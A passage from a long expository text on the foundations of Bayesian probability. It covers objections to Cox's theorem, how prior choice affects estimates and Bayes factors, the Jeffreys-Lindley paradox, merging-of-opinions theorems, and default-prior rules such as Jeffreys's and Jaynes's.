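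Halpern agrees that the theorem holds if the same F and S must serve every subject, and calls this perhaps the most reasonable assumption to add. He still objects that it rules out beliefs with only a few grades. Suppose a doctor uses five: impossible, unlikely, even, likely and certain. If two unrelated events are each unlikely, strict increase requires that both happening be less plausible than "unlikely" but more plausible than "impossible", and the doctor has no such grade. Van Horn remarks that Halpern never says why anyone would want such a coarse scale. People do use coarse scales because they are easier to apply, but the doctor's difficulty is a reason to regard them as rounded versions of a finer scale.

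### Repairs that reach finite problems

The mathematician Jeff Paris had already closed the gap in 1994, in the proof that Van Horn later adapted. He assumed that for any three numbers on the scale, some chain of statements has plausibilities as close to them as one likes. This requires infinitely many statements. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, object that this assumption excludes even a roll of two fair dice. The dice have 36 equally likely outcomes, so no plausibility about them lies between 0 and 1/36. They say the same of Van Horn's version, but Van Horn has an answer, because R4 ranges over states of information, and the same dice might be loaded to any degree.

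Arnborg and Sjödin make the weaker assumption that if a plausibility value occurs somewhere in a problem, one can introduce a new sub-case with that value anywhere else. They reason that the thought process that produced the value in one place could produce it in another, and that if adding the sub-case makes a model contradictory, the model was already defective. Their condition would expose an inconsistency in Halpern's reasoner. The values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 all occur in his example, so one could build a chain containing all three, and the two ways of combining them would give different results.

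Together with Arnborg and Sjödin's more basic assumptions, this is enough to derive probability when the number of plausibility values is finite. It is not enough when there are infinitely many values, as their own counterexample shows. They respond by admitting infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They regard the extra assumptions that would exclude infinitesimals as merely different ways of refusing to allow them. Allowing infinitesimals makes little practical difference, because every finite model that uses them is equivalent to one with ordinary probabilities.

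Terenin and Draper replace density with the assumption that a system that can handle an event must also handle the same event happening again, and must combine the two occurrences by the same function. Repeating an event produces plausibilities that approach impossibility. Terenin and Draper use these plausibilities and those of the corresponding denials, along with a continuity assumption, to extend the grouping equation to the whole scale, which removes the difficulty with two dice. They say they also derive strict increase. Their continuity assumption yields the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive cases add up, which standard probability theory requires and earlier versions of Cox's theorem do not show.

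Terenin and Draper find it striking that their repair relies on repeated events, which are the core of the frequentist interpretation and which Cox had wanted to do without. Their assumption needs only the idea of a second run, not a count of how often anything happens, but a reader who finds it unnatural to imagine a horse race run again may hesitate to accept it. All these repairs also require a commitment beyond the problem at hand, which someone who cares about only twelve possibilities can decline.

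### Statements that are neither true nor false

The theorem also assumes the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is true or false. The proof fails if "A or not A" is no longer certain, or if denying a statement twice no longer restores it. Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, examines these logical assumptions and concludes that the theorem does not show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

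Some everyday statements are too vague to be simply true or false. "Jim is over six feet tall" is true or false even if nobody has measured him, but "Jim is tall" may be only partly true if he is five feet eleven. Van Horn deliberately limits his logic to statements that are either true or false. He suggests treating a vague statement as true or false when that is close enough, or replacing it with a definite one such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This is adequate for most scientific hypotheses, which researchers can state exactly. Quantum physics is harder, because statements about a quantum system do not follow all the ordinary rules for "and" and "or". Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, works out how to describe repeated experiments on such systems, and plans to use the result to study Cox's kind of probability where ordinary logic does not apply.

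### Is probability the only consistent extension of logic?

Technical works such as *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* still cite the theorem as proof that it is. *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (2026) bases its rules on Cox and names three assumptions: real numbers, common sense and consistency. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) is more careful because it makes the claim conditional on accepting Cox's assumptions, though it does not list them.

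Someone who wants a single scale of belief for all true-or-false statements, with continuous and strictly increasing rules that work in every subject, can use only probability or a relabelling of it. Without those requirements, consistency does not force this choice if "consistent" means only "free of conflict with logic". Halpern's reasoner contradicts no rule of logic, and neither does a person who gives 0 both to life near Sirius and to its absence.

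Norton objects to Cox's conditions as a whole, because he thinks they appeal mainly to people who already think of plausibilities as probabilities. He calls the fixed link between the plausibility of a statement and that of its denial "alien and arbitrary" to anyone else, and his chapter *Not Bayes* treats the derivation as one of several circular attempts to justify probability. Caticha partly accepts the point and offers a derivation that starts from "or" and "and" and assumes nothing about denial. In one sense every valid proof is circular, because its conclusion follows from its premises. Cox's theorem is still informative, since few people who accept that F should be continuous and increasing would guess that it must amount to multiplication. But it will not persuade someone who, like Shafer, has a reason to reject representing plausibility by a single number.

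### What even a repaired theorem leaves open

If we accept every requirement, the theorem connects the plausibilities that one system assigns to different states of information, but it does not require anyone to keep the same system over time. Before the patient's recovery, the optimist gave the new drug a probability of 0.5, so afterwards she should give it 0.91. If she instead announces 0.09 and adjusts all her other credences to fit the sceptic's prior, her credences still obey the rules of probability, as they did before the recovery. Calling the change a mistake requires a separate argument for conditionalization.

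The rules also put little restriction on how evidence bears on a hypothesis. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) considers a conclusion and six pieces of evidence, which can arrive in 64 combinations, counting none at all. He points out that any 64 numbers between 0 and 1 can be the probabilities of the conclusion given each combination. He imagines an experimenter who shows people photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all of them men, and asks how likely it is that every priest is male. One person answers 0.1 before the first photograph, 0.9 after one and after two, and 0.1 after three. Even these answers fit the rules, as long as the person believes that the experimenter would almost certainly show no photographs if some priests were women, and would almost certainly stop at two if all were men.

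Cox's theorem shows that some assignment of probabilities exists, but it does not guarantee a model that anyone can use. A full assignment for k statements can need as many as 2^k − 1 numbers, more than a million for twenty statements. Davis gives the example of an employer who sets applicants ten questions and requires five right answers. Nine in ten of those who pass get the job, as does one in ten of those who fail. The rule "predict a job offer for anyone who passes" is right 90 per cent of the time and uses no probability theory. A general probabilistic network linking each question directly to the decision has 1,024 numbers to estimate, which Davis estimates would take about a million records. A much simpler probabilistic model exists, but it only restates the rule. Davis accepts that when a well-grounded probabilistic model is available, applying the laws of probability to it will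 generally work better than other ways of manipulating its numbers.

The theorem also does not determine the priors. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) observes that Cox's axioms, like the standard ones, specify only how to calculate one probability from another. Van Horn treats the choice of priors as a separate issue, although his 2017 theorem derives some numerical values from different requirements.

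Davis's example of the priests shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a person gives a prior probability of 0.1 to all 400,000 priests being men and 0.1 to all being women, and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs of men, the probability that all priests are men is about 0.6. Another person treats each priest's sex as a separate toss of a fair coin. For that person, the eleven photographs are no evidence about the other 399,989 priests, and the probability that all are men remains practically zero.

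The second prior looks absurd for priests, but it is roughly right if the photographs show babies born in Brazil last year. Both priors satisfy every rule Cox derived. Davis thinks using either prior in the wrong case would be far more irrational than judging "A and B" more probable than A, although only the conjunction error breaks a law of probability.

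## How strongly the prior affects conclusions, from few data to many

Two people can follow every rule Cox derived, see the same eleven photographs of priests, and still disagree about whether all priests are men. Prior sensitivity is how much a conclusion changes when the prior changes within reasonable bounds. It depends on the amount of data and on the question. When researchers estimate a quantity such as a recovery rate, a few hundred observations are usually enough for reasonable priors to give nearly the same answer. When they test whether an effect is exactly zero, changing the prior can alter the result by the same factor after a million observations as after a thousand.

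### Estimating a recovery rate

Suppose five patients take a new treatment and four recover. The true recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so a Bayesian needs a prior that covers the whole range. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and larger values of a and b concentrate it more tightly around the mean. Beta(1,1) is flat, so it gives every rate equal weight.

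With this family, updating is a matter of counting. After k recoveries in n patients, a Beta(a,b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior, whose mean is

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

Sosa and colleagues write the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight (a + b)/(a + b + n), and the observed proportion k/n, with weight n/(a + b + n). The prior therefore counts as much as a + b earlier patients, of whom a recovered. The table applies three priors to the five patients, and then to 500 patients of whom 400 recovered.

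| Prior | Prior mean | Counts as | Mean after 4 of 5 | Mean after 400 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 2 patients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.50 | 20 patients | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.20 | 10 patients | 0.40 | 0.79 |

After five patients, the choice of prior could easily change a decision. The probability that the treatment cures more than half of patients is 0.89 under Beta(1,1), 0.73 under Beta(10,10) and only 0.21 under Beta(2,8). Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10) have the same mean, so their results differ only because Beta(10,10) is more concentrated around it. After 500 patients, the three estimates lie within about 0.01 of one another, which is less than the standard deviation of each (about 0.018). Once there are far more real patients than the number the prior is equivalent to, doubling the data roughly halves the disagreement.

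Counting the prior in patients also makes the charge of subjectivity more precise. If someone chose Beta(2,8) because two of ten real patients had recovered on the same treatment, the prior summarizes earlier data. If there were no such patients, they have to explain why their opinion should count as much as data from ten patients. Formal rules for choosing a prior, described in the next section, mostly give it the weight of two patients or fewer.

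The same arithmetic applies to the average of a set of measurements. If each measurement has variance s² and the normal prior for the true average has variance t², the prior counts as s²/t² measurements. It can still distort the estimate if it is badly misplaced. Suppose five measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, average 0, and the prior is normal, centred at 12, with a standard deviation of 1. The prior counts as one measurement of 12, so the posterior mean is 12/6, or 2. Sosa and colleagues point out that a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, has limited influence. With the same centre and a scale of 1, it would move the estimate to about 0.2, and moving its centre from 12 to 1,000 would make no further difference.

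### Testing whether an effect is exactly zero

Researchers often want to know whether an effect exists at all. The null hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the alternative is that it is not. Because the alternative doesn't specify the effect's size, the Bayes factor comparing the two requires a prior for that size.

A common choice is a normal prior with its centre at zero and variance t². Let n be the number of observations, s² the variance of one of them, and z the observed average divided by its standard error, s/√n. The Bayes factor for the null against the alternative is then

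BF01 = √(1 + r) × exp(−(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)), where r = n t²/s²

Values above 1 favour the null. The prior counts as s²/t² observations, so r is the number of real observations divided by s²/t².

If the null is true, z is at least 1.96 away from zero 5 per cent of the time. Frequentists call this percentage the p-value, and by convention call a result significant when it is below 5 per cent. For a result exactly on that threshold, the Bayes factor is 0.54 when r is 1, 1.5 when r is 100, and 14.7 when r is 10,000. Someone who began with even odds would then give the null a probability of 0.35, 0.60 or 0.94 respectively.

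Lovric (2025) proves in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that whenever z is above 1 or below −1, the Bayes factor equals 1 at exactly one positive value of r. Narrower priors favour the alternative and wider ones favour the null. At z = 1.96, this value of r is 41.6. Lovric gives an example with 50 observations and z = 2.0. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.8, in units of the spread of one observation, gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, which favours the alternative. A standard deviation of 1.5 gives 1.47, which favours the null. Lovric describes these as opposite conclusions from identical data.

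The two analysts' results point in opposite directions, but the practical difference is small. Starting from even odds, one gives the null a probability of 0.45 and the other gives it 0.60, so neither has learned much. With a z of 3 and 50 observations, the evidence switches to favoring the null only when the prior standard deviation exceeds 12.7, which would mean expecting effects far larger than those found in most sciences.

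Sensitivity to the prior is more troubling in large samples. With 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is 0.62 if the prior standard deviation is 0.05 and 20.7 if it is 2. Even at z = 3, with the same sample size, the Bayes factor switches from favoring the alternative to favoring the null at a prior standard deviation of about 1.3, well within the range that Lovric considers defensible.

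The sensitivity is also lopsided. The Bayes factor is smallest when r = z² − 1, where it equals 0.47 for z = 1.96. So no prior of this form can make a barely significant result count more than about 2 to 1 against the null, but a wide enough prior can make it count arbitrarily strongly for the null. This misleads researchers who choose a very wide prior to be neutral. Widening the prior reduces its influence in estimation, but in testing it moves almost all of the alternative's probability to effects that the data exclude. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) relates this to the difficulty of using improper priors, which are so wide that their total probability is infinite.

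A defender can reply that the width of the prior is part of the hypothesis. "The effect is typically about 0.05" and "the effect is typically about 2" are different claims, and an observed average of 0.028 is good evidence against the second. On this view the Bayes factors of 0.62 and 20.7 are both correct, because they test different hypotheses. The reply works well when a theory predicts the size of an effect, but many theories predict only that an effect exists, so somebody has to choose the width on other grounds.

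### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who pioneered Bayesian testing, noted in 1939 that Bayes factors and p-values change differently with sample size. Lindley made the conflict famous in 1957. If the z-statistic stays at 1.96 as the number of observations grows, the p-value stays at 0.05, but the Bayes factor in favour of the null grows without limit. When the prior for the effect has the same standard deviation as a single observation, the Bayes factor reaches 19 at about 17,000 observations. A frequentist then rejects the null at the 5 per cent level, while a Bayesian who started from even odds is 95 per cent sure that it is true. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that this happens with almost any prior for the size of the effect.

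For large samples the formula simplifies to a form discussed by Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*:

BF01 ≈ t/(s/√n) × exp(−z²/2)

The last factor compares the null with the single effect size that fits the data best. It is 0.15 at z = 1.96 whatever the sample size, so the null always does badly on this comparison. The factor before it arises because the alternative's likelihood is averaged over its prior. That prior covers a range of effects about t wide, but the data fit only those within a few multiples of s/√n of the observed average. As the sample grows, this band narrows and contains a smaller share of the prior, so the average likelihood falls relative to the best one. Jaynes and others regard this as a reasonable penalty for a vague hypothesis and name it after Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

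Lindley's original version left out the width of the prior. Maurice Bartlett pointed this out in the same year and wrote that including it makes the null's probability "much more arbitrary". In the simplified formula, the Bayes factor is proportional to the prior's width, so doubling the width doubles the Bayes factor, whether there are a thousand observations or a million.

Estimation avoids this problem because the prior's height cancels. Once the data have narrowed the plausible effects to a small band, the prior has nearly the same height everywhere in the band, so that height drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In a test, the height multiplies only the alternative's side. It does not cancel, because the null has a separate lump of probability at a single point.

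More data can still settle the question. As the sample grows, z stays at 1.96 only if the observed effect shrinks. If the true effect is fixed at, say, a tenth of the spread of one observation, then 5,000 observations will give a z of about 7. A researcher with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 then gets a Bayes factor of about two billion to one against the null, and a researcher with a standard deviation of 5 gets about two hundred million to one. They still differ by a factor of ten, but that hardly matters when the evidence is this strong. It does matter for borderline results, which can occur at any sample size.

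The paradox's practical importance depends on whether a null can be exactly true. Many statisticians doubt that it ever is, especially in the social sciences. Cousins argues that particle physics is different, because physicists often believe that a null such as the Standard Model holds to far greater precision than they can measure. He shows that the paradox requires the width of the null to be much smaller than the measurement error, and the error to be much smaller than the range of effects under the alternative. In some physics searches these sizes differ so much that the averaging penalty can reverse a result at z = 4, where the best-fitting effect makes the data about 3,000 times as probable as the null does.

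The same analysis suggests that the paradox stops with enough data. If "no effect" really means "an effect smaller than 0.01", a single point is no longer a good approximation to the null once the measurement error falls below 0.01.

Cousins found no consensus on how to resolve the conflict. Berger and José Bernardo, both prominent objective Bayesians, recommend fundamentally different methods of testing. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) shows that one objective choice of prior removes the dependence on sample size, but calls this only a partial remedy.

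### When opinions must converge

Several theorems give conditions under which the prior's effect disappears as data accumulate. Savage proved an early one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Suppose a person has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, gives each a probability above zero, and makes independent observations of the same kind. Suppose also that no two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible observation. Then, with probability 1, the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. Two people who meet these conditions will therefore, with probability 1, end up agreeing, even if they started with different priors.

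Such convergence can be fast. If each observation is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival, twenty observations multiply the odds by 2^20, or 1,048,576. A person who began at a million to one against the first hypothesis would then think it slightly more likely than not, and ten more observations would raise the probability above 0.999. No fixed number of observations is enough for every prior, as Kyburg's result implies, but each further factor of a thousand in the prior odds requires only about ten more. With weaker evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of 1.1, it takes 145 observations to offset odds of a million to one.

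The calculation assumes that the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Twenty newspaper articles based on one press release are much closer to one observation than to twenty.

The merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, concerns two people who assign probabilities to everything that could happen in an endless sequence of observations. If they give probability zero to the same events, each is certain that their opinions will merge. The theorem does not require a finite list of hypotheses or independent observations. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) stresses that this merging is strong because it covers all future events at once. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition about zero probabilities is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

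Merging can be slow by this strict standard. In an example from QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two people watch a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts with a Beta(1,8) prior, with a mean of 0.11, and the other with a Beta(8,1) prior, with a mean of 0.89. After 600 flips, their probabilities for heads on the next flip differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities that the coin's long-run share of heads is above about 0.64 still differ by 0.23. This largest gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 14,000 flips.

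The lecture also points out that the theorem guarantees only that each person is certain, by their own probabilities, that their opinions will merge. This allows exceptions to which both give probability zero. Both people spread their priors smoothly over all possible rates, so both give probability zero to a rate of exactly 0.65, as to every other exact rate. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore does not cover this coin.

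The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. The observations must be independent and come from a correct model with a fixed number of unknown quantities and a smooth likelihood. The set of possible outcomes must not depend on the unknown quantities, and the prior must be continuous and above zero around their true values. As the data grow, the posterior then approaches a normal curve centred on the estimate that best fits the data, with a width that does not depend on the prior. In large samples, a Bayesian's 95 per cent interval therefore nearly coincides with a frequentist's and contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated studies. This supports Bayesian updating in two of the four senses of objectivity, convergence and calibration. The theorem applies to estimation, however, and Sosa and colleagues note that the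 agreement does not generally extend to testing.

### Probabilities of zero

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence. Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

People can break the rule without noticing. Suppose somebody is sure that a coin is biased towards tails and spreads the prior for its share of heads evenly between 0 and 0.5. If the coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time, more flips will concentrate the posterior just below 0.5. The estimate of another observer, whose prior covers the whole range, will approach 0.65, so the two will never agree.

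Zero prior probabilities are harder to detect when both observers share them, because they cause no disagreement. Suppose both observers assume that the flips are independent, but the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. Their opinions will converge, with growing certainty, on a share of heads of 0.5, and both will give heads a probability of about one half on every flip, although the sequence is easy to predict. Updating cannot correct this because neither prior included an alternating coin. Somebody has to notice the pattern and change the model.

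### Quantities that the data cannot identify

Sometimes two possible hypotheses give exactly the same probability to every result a study could produce. Statisticians say that such a study cannot identify which is true.

Suppose a medical test never gives a false positive but misses an unknown share of infected people. In a survey, the share of people who test positive is the share infected multiplied by the share of infections that the test detects. A very large survey might establish that this product is 0.2. That result fits a test that detects 90 per cent of infections when about 22 per cent of people are infected, and it fits equally well a test that detects 50 per cent when 40 per cent are infected.

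Suppose two researchers start with the same flat prior for the share of people infected but disagree about the test. One gives odds of 9 to 1 that it detects 90 per cent of infections rather than 50 per cent, and the other gives odds of 1 to 9. After the survey, the first estimates that 25 per cent of people are infected and the second estimates 39 per cent. Giving the same test to another million people would not bring them closer, because a sensitive test with fewer infections and a less sensitive test with more infections would produce the same results. The researchers do agree about how many of the next thousand people will test positive, so the merging theorem holds, but it concerns future observations, and the survey does not observe who is really infected. To resolve their disagreement, they need a different kind of data, such as results from a more accurate test on some of the same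 people.

### Infinitely many unknowns

David Freedman showed in 1963 that when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true distribution as data accumulate, provided the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this can fail: Freedman constructed a prior that meets the condition, yet its posterior concentrates on a different distribution.

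Freedman's prior was artificial, but in 1986 he and Persi Diaconis found more natural cases. In one, a researcher repeatedly measures a constant, with errors whose distribution is unknown but symmetric. The researcher uses an ordinary prior for the constant and a standard type of prior, based on a Dirichlet process, for the error distribution. For some true error distributions, the posterior for the constant keeps swinging between two wrong values no matter how many measurements the researcher takes.

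Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under broad conditions, a Bayesian gives probability zero to the posterior failing to reach the truth as data accumulate. This is little reassurance to anyone who doesn't share the prior, because the Bayesian is certain of success only because the prior gives no probability to the cases in which the posterior fails.

The failures depend on having infinitely many unknowns, so they don't affect estimates of the recovery rate or the average of a set of measurements. A stricter requirement on the prior can also prevent them. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior will concentrate around the true distribution if the prior gives positive probability to distributions close to the truth, with closeness measured by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Statisticians who use very flexible models now often check conditions of this type before trusting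 a prior. Critics such as Ya'acov Ritov have raised further difficulties about models with very many unknowns, which bear on whether to abandon Bayesian methods.

### When people disagree about the likelihood

The examples so far mostly assume that people agree on how probable the evidence is under each precisely stated hypothesis. People often disagree about this, especially when the evidence is something another person has said.

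Suppose two readers each give a probability of 0.5 that a common painkiller is safe, and then a newspaper reports that it is unsafe. The first reader trusts the paper, and thinks it would publish the report with probability 0.9 if the drug were unsafe and 0.1 if it were safe. The second thinks the paper lies, and reverses the two numbers. For the first reader the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1/9, so the probability that the drug is safe falls to 0.1. For the second it is 9, and the probability rises to 0.9. Both readers applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same report, but they reached opposite conclusions because they held different beliefs about the paper.

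Jaynes discussed this kind of divergence in his textbook, and XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* works through the arithmetic of his example. A Mr N. announces on television that a drug is unsafe. Three viewers all think he would certainly say this if the drug were unsafe. Viewers A and C both start with a probability of 0.9 that the drug is safe, and B starts with 0.1. They differ on how likely he would be to say this about a safe drug, which A puts at 0.01, B at 0.3 and C at 0.99. Afterwards A's probability that the drug is safe is 0.083, B's is 0.032 and C's is 0.899. A started with the same prior as C but now nearly agrees with B.

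Viewer C distrusts Mr N. almost completely, but the announcement still lowers C's probability very slightly. A person's probability moves the other way, as the second newspaper reader's did, only if they think the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

Jaynes was not careful about this distinction. In a passage that the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces, he discussed reports that a Mrs Stewart had shown extrasensory perception, and argued that hearing such a claim has the opposite of its intended effect if we think deception more probable than the ability. Suppose a reader gives the ability a probability of one in a million and deception one in a thousand, and thinks that either would lead to the report and nothing else would. After the report, the probability of deception is about 0.999 and that of the ability about 0.001.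 The reader is now almost certain of fraud, which is presumably what Jaynes meant, but the ability has become about a thousand times more probable. A comment under the blog post makes the same objection, that a suspected liar's claim should still count slightly in its favour if he is at all more likely to make it when it is true.

Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives the exact condition. Evidence drives two people further apart about a statement, each in the direction they already leaned, exactly when the likelihood ratio for that statement is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the other. The condition also covers people who start with equal probabilities, like the newspaper readers.

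Two people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, even if neither suspects a lie. In one example, two polling experts forecast an election in which each of two parties has two possible candidates. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 probability of winning, and the second expert gives it 7/12. They then learn which candidate each party has nominated. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, so her probability for the first party falls to 1/3. The second expert thinks the first party has picked the strongest candidate of all, so his probability rises to 2/3. The hypothesis "the first party wins" covers different candidates, so its likelihood depends on how each expert had divided the probability among them. The Bayes factor is sensitive to the prior for the same reason.

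Psychologists have used divergence as evidence of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Lee Ross and Craig Anderson wrote in 1982 that this was contrary to "any normative strategy imaginable". Nielsen and Stewart's condition shows that Ross and Anderson's claim was too strong, because people who disagree about which studies are trustworthy could react this way while updating correctly. It does not show that the participants had good reasons for their opinions about the studies.

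Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, finds that evidence that two issues are linked can push people apart on both. Suppose one person gives two unrelated claims probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.4. Both then learn that the claims are either both true or both false. The first person's probability for each claim rises to 0.86, and the second person's falls to 0.14. Danenberg also proves that some stronger forms of polarization, which involve more than the probabilities for separate issues, are impossible for Bayesians.

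More evidence can resolve a disagreement about a source's reliability if some of that evidence tests the source itself. If the two newspaper readers later see independent tests of twenty drugs the paper has written about, they will learn how often it is right and come to agree about it, provided neither had ruled out being mistaken. If the paper reports only on things nobody can check, its reliability is another quantity that the data cannot identify, and the readers may still disagree however many issues they read.

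## Rules meant to fix the prior without personal opinion

When data are few, or cannot identify the quantity of interest, the prior strongly affects the conclusion. Objective Bayesians have therefore looked for rules that derive a prior from the description of a problem, so that everyone who applies a rule to the same problem gets the same prior. Statisticians call the result a default prior. The rules start from different inputs, such as a list of cases, a likelihood or a known average. Each works well on some problems, but they fail on different ones and can disagree with one another.

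### Equal probabilities for equal ignorance

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which Laplace used widely. It assigns the same probability to each of a set of mutually exclusive cases if the available information gives no reason to favour one over another. A card from a shuffled deck therefore has a 1/52 chance of being the seven of diamonds.

The rule gives conflicting answers when there is more than one reasonable list of possibilities. Shafer's question about life near Sirius gets the answer 1/2 or 1/3, depending on whether the list mentions planets. Continuous quantities cause even more trouble. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If all side lengths are equally probable, the probability that the next cube's side is under 1 centimetre is 1/2. If all face areas up to 4 square centimetres are equally probable,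 it is 1/4. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally probable, it is 1/8. Berger (2005), in *Objective Bayesian Statistical Inference*, recalls that George Boole, Venn and others made this complaint for fifty years before Fisher and Jerzy Neyman developed alternatives to Bayesian methods.

Van Horn's reply about Sirius, that different lists express different information, also applies to the cubes. Someone who treats volume as uniform expects seven cubes in eight to have sides longer than 1 centimetre, while someone who treats side length as uniform expects only half to. These are different claims about the factory, so the same knowledge cannot justify both. Jaynes accepted that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior. He thought the solution was to state more exactly what a person is ignorant of.

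### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. Its input is the likelihood for the planned experiment, and it uses a quantity called the Fisher information:

I(θ) = the average of (slope of log P(D | θ))² over the data D that θ would produce

The slope is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as the unknown quantity θ changes. The information I(θ) is therefore high where the data make it easy to distinguish θ from nearby values. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ). If we replace θ with its cube or logarithm, this square root changes by exactly the factor needed to keep every probability the same.

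For the factory's cubes, the answer depends on how the customer will measure them. If she uses a ruler whose typical error is the same for small and large cubes, the information is the same at every side length, so the prior is flat in side length and the answer is 1/2. If she uses the same ruler but describes the cubes by volume, the rule produces a prior that favours small volumes, and the answer is still 1/2. But if she weighs the cubes on a scale with a constant error, the information is constant in volume, and the answer is 1/8. The rule settles the choice between side length and volume by using a fact about the instrument, which seems to have no bearing on what the factory makes.

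The same thing happens with sampling plans. If a doctor decides in advance to treat five patients, Jeffreys's prior for the recovery rate is Beta(1/2, 1/2). If she instead decides to stop after the fourth recovery, the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Suppose four of the first five patients recover, including the fifth. The estimated recovery rate is 0.75 under the first plan and 0.73 under the second, although the results are the same. This conflicts with the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence from the data is in the likelihood.

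*Inferential Models* (Liu, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which the prior depends on which data the analyst uses first. Two measurements each have a known mean of 0 and variance of 1, and an unknown correlation ρ. Their sum and difference are independent, and each carries information about ρ. An analyst who applies Jeffreys's rule to the sums and then updates on the differences starts from a prior proportional to 1/(1 + ρ). Starting with the differences gives a prior proportional to 1/(1 − ρ). The first prior makes a correlation near −0.5 three times as probable as one near 0.5, and the second does the reverse. Applying the rule to all the data at once gives a third prior, which makes the two equally probable. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in either order if the analyst keeps the same prior.

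When there are many unknowns, Jeffreys's rule can give a wrong answer that more data do not correct. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of thousands of samples twice to find out how variable its scale is. Every sample has its own unknown weight. As the number of samples grows, the posterior from Jeffreys's rule settles on half the true variance of the scale's readings. Berger lists this problem, named after Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, among the ways default priors can go wrong.

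### Indifference between problems

Jaynes proposed applying indifference to whole problems rather than to individual cases. He looked for changes to a problem that would leave an ignorant person's state of knowledge unchanged, and required the prior to stay the same under them. Mathematicians call a family of such changes a transformation group.

Suppose two people want to estimate an unknown length s and know nothing about its size. One works in centimetres and the other in inches. They have the same information about their respective numbers, so by Jaynes's demand they should use the same prior f. They are also describing the same length, so their probabilities for it must agree. Both conditions hold for every change of units only if f(s) is proportional to 1/s. This prior gives lengths between 1 and 10 the same probability as lengths between 10 and 100.

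It also removes the disagreement about the cube, because a prior of 1/s for the side implies a prior of the same form for the area and the volume. If the customer knows that sides lie between 0.5 and 2 centimetres, the probability of a side under 1 centimetre is 1/2, whichever quantity she uses. But this probability depends heavily on the lower limit. It rises to 0.87 if the limit is 0.01 centimetres, and if the limit is zero, the prior is improper and gives no answer.

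Jaynes used the same method on a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. Someone draws a straight line at random across a circle, and the question is how likely the part inside the circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in it. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether one assumes a uniform distribution for the line's distance from the centre, the two points where it crosses the circle, or the midpoint between them. Jaynes pointed out that the question does not state exactly where the circle is, so a slight shift of the circle should make no difference. Only the answer 1/2 meets this condition.

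For an unknown success rate θ, Jaynes imagined a large population of people who held every sort of opinion about it. A new piece of evidence multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor. If the distribution of opinion stays the same whatever that factor is, it must be proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is called the Haldane prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. It puts great weight near 0 and 1, which Jaynes defended with the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. After seeing one sample dissolve in water, a chemist concludes that the rest will too, but a flat prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving.

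Jaynes recommended the flat prior instead of the Haldane prior for people who already know that both outcomes are possible, because someone who starts with the Haldane prior and sees one success and one failure ends up with a flat prior. He also conceded that these priors do not strictly describe any realistic state of knowledge, because people always know something about the scale of a problem, and no problem on Earth would stay the same if its location moved to the Andromeda nebula.

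### Maximum entropy

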